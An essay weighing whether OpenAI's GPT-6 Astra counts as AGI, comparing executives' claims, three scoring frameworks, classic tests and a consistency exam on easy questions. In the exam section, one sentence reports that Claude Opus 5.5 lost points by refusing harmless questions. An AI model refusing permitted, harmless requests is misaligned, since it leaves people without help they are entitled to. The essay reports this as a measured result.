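When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he added, as Information Age reports. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, saying that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun and that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't worked out that way.

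A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so he was not a disinterested judge. He also seems to use the term loosely. AGI is supposed to be general, but he told an earnings call that "we" had already achieved it for many tasks, and then called the milestone meaningless, according to *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

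AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It also quotes Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there", and links the quote to the Stratechery interview. That sentence isn't in the interview's published transcript, and it fits Axios' account of the press briefing much better.

### Eighty per cent, and the end of the year

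Claims also circulated around the launch that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI and that it would get there by the end of 2026.

The year-end forecast comes from interviews that OpenAI's leaders gave to TIME for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). The newsletter Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) summarises the chief executive, Sam Altman, as estimating that OpenAI would declare AGI "achieved internally" by December. In 钛媒体's fuller version, Altman said that OpenAI was not quite there, but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Altman is predicting what he will call a system that people outside the company may be unable to examine.

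The 80% figure has a less certain origin. 钛媒体 attributes it to Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, in late August, but doesn't say where he gave it. *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, an item from coverage of Elon Musk's legal battle with the company, attributes the same number to Brockman. He explained that the models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world". His missing 20% would then be largely the work of getting software and customers ready for the models, whereas a researcher might think it was an ability nobody yet knows how to build. Neither report explains what 100% would include, so the figure is better read as an impression than as a measurement.

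Altman had been more specific in August 2025, a year earlier, when he said that GPT-5 was missing "many things quite important", such as the ability to keep learning after its release, according to *‘It’s missing something’* (2025). Astra's weights don't change in use either. But when Stratechery's interviewer raised this, Brockman said that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad of notes is a detail, as long as the system adapts to its user. He may be right, but if OpenAI now counts notes as learning, some of its apparent progress towards AGI since 2025 comes from relaxing a requirement.

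Latent Space reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also described Astra more modestly, as the "Automated AI Research Intern" he had hoped to have by September. An intern can be very useful, but few people would use an intern's abilities as the standard for human-level intelligence.

钛媒体 suggests that, to settle the year-end claim fairly, OpenAI would have to show that its internal system clearly outperforms people on a broad, independently chosen sample of economically valuable tasks. Researchers have proposed at least three answers to the remaining questions of which abilities to sample and how to combine the results.

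### Adding up ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about AI, both co-wrote it. The paper's list of cognitive abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different mental tests and using statistics to find which scores rise and fall together. Almost all major IQ tests now draw on this theory.

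The framework covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and divides them into narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2 points each. One common-sense question asks what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. A system that scored all 100 points would count as AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
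|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points in two years, but none came from storing memories, retrieving them or working faster. Retrieval here means recalling what the model already knows without making things up. Storage means learning something new and keeping it, and the tests include recalling the gist of a story and applying a user's corrections over time without a reminder. ChatGPT already had a memory feature when GPT-5 came out, which evidently earned no points.

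Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying fixed questions, so anyone can score a new model by hand. This makes the framework harder to game, but two assessors could disagree about borderline answers. The published scores stop at GPT-5. Astra would probably score higher than GPT-5 on reasoning, because one of the tests requires inferring an unstated rule from feedback, and Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that it is very good at this. Its storage score would depend on whether the assessor accepted notes and stored profiles, a point on which Brockman and his critics disagree.

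The total score is based on what educated people can typically do, not on the combined expertise of every profession, and it leaves out physical skills. According to the paper, the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

Equal weights are simple but give strange results. A system that was perfect at everything except storing new memories would score 90%, even though it would have to relearn its job every day. A system that was perfect at everything except speed would get the same score, though it could eventually do nearly any mental job.

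### Penalising the weakest ability

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. In people, mental abilities depend on one another, and a poor working memory, for instance, can hold back reasoning. The paper therefore replaces the average with a family of averages that become stricter as a number $p$ falls:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

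Here $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ are the scores on the $n$ abilities, each out of 100. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ scores together and takes the $n$th root. With $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. No single value of $p$ is obviously correct, so the final "coherence" score averages the results over the whole range:

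$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \text{AGI}_p \, dp$$

A system that scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth has an ordinary average of $(9 \times 90 + 0)/10 = 81$. Its geometric mean is 0, because that method multiplies the scores together. A system that scores 60 on all ten gets 60 by either method, so the two methods rank these systems in opposite orders.

| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
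|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 90, one at 0 | 81 | 0 | About 34 |
| All ten at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 24 |

The 58 for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in the previous table. The 16 is odder, because GPT-5 scored nothing for storage and its geometric mean should therefore be 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number. A floor of 0.0001 points reproduces the published 16, and would give the first system in the table a geometric mean of about 23 and the coherence score shown. A floor a hundred times smaller would lower that system's geometric mean to about 14. No tester could detect the difference between those floors, so the score of any system with a zero partly reflects an arbitrary setting.

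The paper also includes a speculative "GPT-6?", which is GPT-5 with only its storage score changed, from 0 to 30. This raises the ordinary average by only 3 points but the geometric mean from 16 to about 55. The example is hypothetical and predates the real GPT-6, so it is not a rescoring of an actual model.

Fourati supports the stricter score by noting that GPT-5's 24% is fairly close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle benchmark, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common scale, and a comparison with an easier benchmark would have seemed to support a more generous formula.

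A zero also probably doesn't always cripple a system. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and the formula would treat her much like a system without memory, though her intelligence is clearly general. But a person who could form no new memories would struggle to hold almost any job. The formula treats all ten abilities alike, so it can't reflect how much it matters which one is missing.

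### Comparing a system with a sample of adults

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for assessing a system on ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would give several tasks to both the system and a large, representative sample of adults, then calculate the share of people the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles rather than a single total.

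The tasks should be held out so that developers can't see them in advance and train on them, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results. People and systems should work under the same conditions, so if Astra can search the web, the people it is compared with should be able to search it too. Because the framework applies to whole systems, Astra would take the tests with OpenAI's memory features switched on. With those features, it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 instead of 62.7%.

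The researchers don't set a pass mark for AGI. They write that a system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle in at least some real situations, and that one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many. Most people would fail the second condition. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is higher, but it is certainly below half.

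The paper includes three hypothetical profiles but none of a real system. At the time, good tests were scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of those for other faculties were public. DeepMind was building private tests with academic researchers. Of the three frameworks, this one is the most careful about human comparisons, but it is also the only one without results.

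| | Ten-ability score | Coherence score | DeepMind profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of comparison | A well-educated adult | The same, in its main example | A sample of adults with at least a high-school education |
| Form of the result | One percentage | One percentage | Ten percentiles |
| Cost of having no lasting memory | 10 points | Most of the score, in many cases | A low percentile on memory, and probably on learning |
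| Published results | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | GPT-4 and GPT-5, plus models on other benchmarks | None for a real system |

### Astra against the older tests

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society, which is linked to a conference and a journal on general intelligence, compared the model's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950. It began by conceding that no test is generally accepted.

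Astra's scores are very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (which tests command-line work) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Its near-perfect mathematics score is therefore a poor guide to its performance on the other tests. The 41.4% isn't necessarily below the human level, since skilled people might also fail many of the tasks.

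Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra solved the problem, and Astra then put the solution into formal language and verified it. As AGI Society points out, abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. Crediting Astra with the discovery therefore means judging OpenAI's models as a group rather than Astra alone.

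For two of the oldest tests, the comparison includes evidence only from earlier GPT models. In Turing's Imitation Game, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. In the Lovelace Test, a system has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. It is unclear whether Astra would pass the Lovelace Test, because its designers can describe in general how they trained it to find proofs, but nobody can trace in detail how a large network arrives at a particular proof.

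Other proposals need more than a language model. In Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, a machine has to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee, so Astra would need a robot body. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's Employment Test measures whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid to do, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter. No one has tested Astra on anything like a full set of jobs, but it completed only about 21% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional's standard. According to the comparison, which also covers benchmarks for robots, laboratory science and driving, several proposed dimensions of intelligence remain untested on Astra.

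An untested ability isn't necessarily a missing one, but a person who claims generality has to supply the evidence for it.

The Marcus–Brundage tasks are a more recent attempt to choose the criteria in advance. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose ten very different tasks and agreed that if AI could do eight of them by the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game, writing long programs without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Three require work at the level of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Marcus referred to the tasks in his reply to Huang.

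Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes solution is good evidence that it could do the proof task. Its ARC-AGI-3 scores are some evidence that it could do the video game task, though those grid puzzles are far simpler than a commercial game. Astra would still need to succeed on at least one of the three prize-level tasks to reach eight. Very few people could do that, and probably nobody could do eight of the ten. A system that passed would count as AGI by most people's standards, but one that failed could still match an ordinary educated adult.

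### What specialists said was missing

Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the term AGI, has used Astra and told Musser that it only does what he could do himself, but faster. He finds that it lacks a creative spark. Brockman gave Stratechery a similar account, though he didn't mean it as a criticism. He said OpenAI's engineers used one of their models to improve a chip's design. About a month before a deadline, they chose to have it look for more improvements rather than study the ones it had made. When they later read the changes, they found ideas from their own list that they would never have got round to.

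Goertzel's remark can also support the opposite conclusion, because he has spent decades in research, and a system that could match him on whatever he asked of it would be far above the median adult on those tasks. His objection applies only to a definition of AGI that requires original thought. Altman himself uses something like that definition, since eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reports that he linked Astra's closeness to AGI with its ability to generate genuinely new knowledge.

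Joscha Bach's complaint is about efficiency. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn and reason better despite having read far less. None of the developers' definitions includes this demanding standard. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has long argued that language models cannot lead to AGI at all, according to 钛媒体. He thinks developers need "world models", which learn to predict how the world behaves. Brockman considers the matter settled, and said of text models in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, "it is going to go to AGI". Neither prediction helps to decide whether Astra has already reached AGI.

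Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". A high score shows that a system does well on a benchmark, but can't by itself show that the system belongs to a new category of intelligence. She does not believe Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. Strictly, though, the lack of a stable definition leaves open whether Astra is AGI.

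Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra couldn't, a claim that researchers can check.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Two months later, researchers at Google published a test of almost exactly this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models had to answer without tools.

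The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three close variants. To find out whether a model is consistent, the researchers asked every question six times. If a model gets $c$ of its $n$ answers right, the chance that $k$ answers drawn from them are all right is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass^k requires all $k$ answers to be right, whereas pass@k requires only one. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its single-try score is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the answers include a right one. Its pass^4 is $5/15$, or 33%, because 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers are entirely correct. For a whole family, the researchers multiply the four pass^4 scores to get the chance that all 16 answers are right.

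| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 59% of the time, because $0.968^{16} \approx 0.59$. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. It got about 2% of the questions wrong on all four attempts. Across the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Opus 5.5 also lost 4.4 points by refusing to answer some harmless questions.

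About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects that partly hide each other. More reasoning did little to fix these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and step-by-step tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. A model that misreads a picture will reason from incorrect information. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the usual solution to a famous riddle even though a key detail had been changed.

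Walsh is probably right, although nobody gave the exam to eight-year-olds. But the results are less damaging to Astra than they first appear. On the original questions that survived the researchers' checks, people working alone were right 90.8% of the time, several points below Astra's single-try score on the full set. The selection also favoured people. The researchers wrote questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, then kept only those that at least three of four people solved. Before that filter, people were right only 80.3% of the time. On one question, three of the four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

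Nobody asked the people the same thing 16 times, either. A person with a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. People's errors surely aren't independent, so this doesn't estimate how they would actually do. But it means that Astra's 83.4% is evidence that it is unreliable, though not that it is less reliable than a person.

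More tellingly, people did worst on mathematics and verbal reasoning and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse. This matters when a person supervises a system, because she will tend to check the parts she finds hard and trust the system with the parts she finds easy, such as counting objects in a picture.

The right score depends on the job. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one correct proof and can discard the failed attempts, so pass@k suits her work. A clinic that lets a system read medicine labels unsupervised needs it to be right every time. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous, so a score for consistency is more relevant to that definition than a peak score.

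### The best case that AGI is here

People who think AGI has arrived can point out that their critics keep using standards no human meets. An educated adult can't do Nobel-level science, makes mistakes on easy questions, and would score no better than the median on at least some mental faculties, yet nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence.

People judging a claim to have reached AGI can separate generality from skill, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas does when he argues that mastering language made the models general. One objection is that language is a separate faculty in people, since someone who loses it through brain damage can still play chess or compose music. He told Musser that language models are different because they have no clean boundary between linguistic and reasoning abilities.

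Astra, which came three years after the models he first had in mind, has that breadth and much more skill. It works near or above expert level in much of mathematics and on well-defined physics calculations, and it can operate ordinary software through the screen. Brockman told Stratechery that the ability to operate software mattered most to him. Until recently, engineers had to write a special connector for every program that a model used. A model that works with a screen, keyboard and mouse can in principle use any program that a person can.

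Defenders can agree with the software developer Manton Reece that good notes come very close to learning. The scratchpad approach has gone much further than its designers expected. Brockman said that two years earlier OpenAI would have thought very long context windows essential. He also said that some of the instructions it had painstakingly written for its models now make Astra perform worse, because Astra finds better methods by itself.

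Finally, the systems do a lot of real work. OpenAI's *the work now within reach* reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, before Astra's release. This figure measures how long agents worked, not how much they achieved, and people still set the priorities and judged the results. But it is hard to imagine a research laboratory using that much labour from a tool that could only imitate text.

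This is a strong case that Astra is AGI under a definition that requires breadth and performance around that of an educated adult, but not a body. The case is much weaker under a definition that requires lasting improvement in skill, since a good set of notes doesn't prove that a system gets better at a trade with practice. It is also weaker under OpenAI's charter, which would require Astra to outperform people at most paid work, including work that nobody has tested it on.
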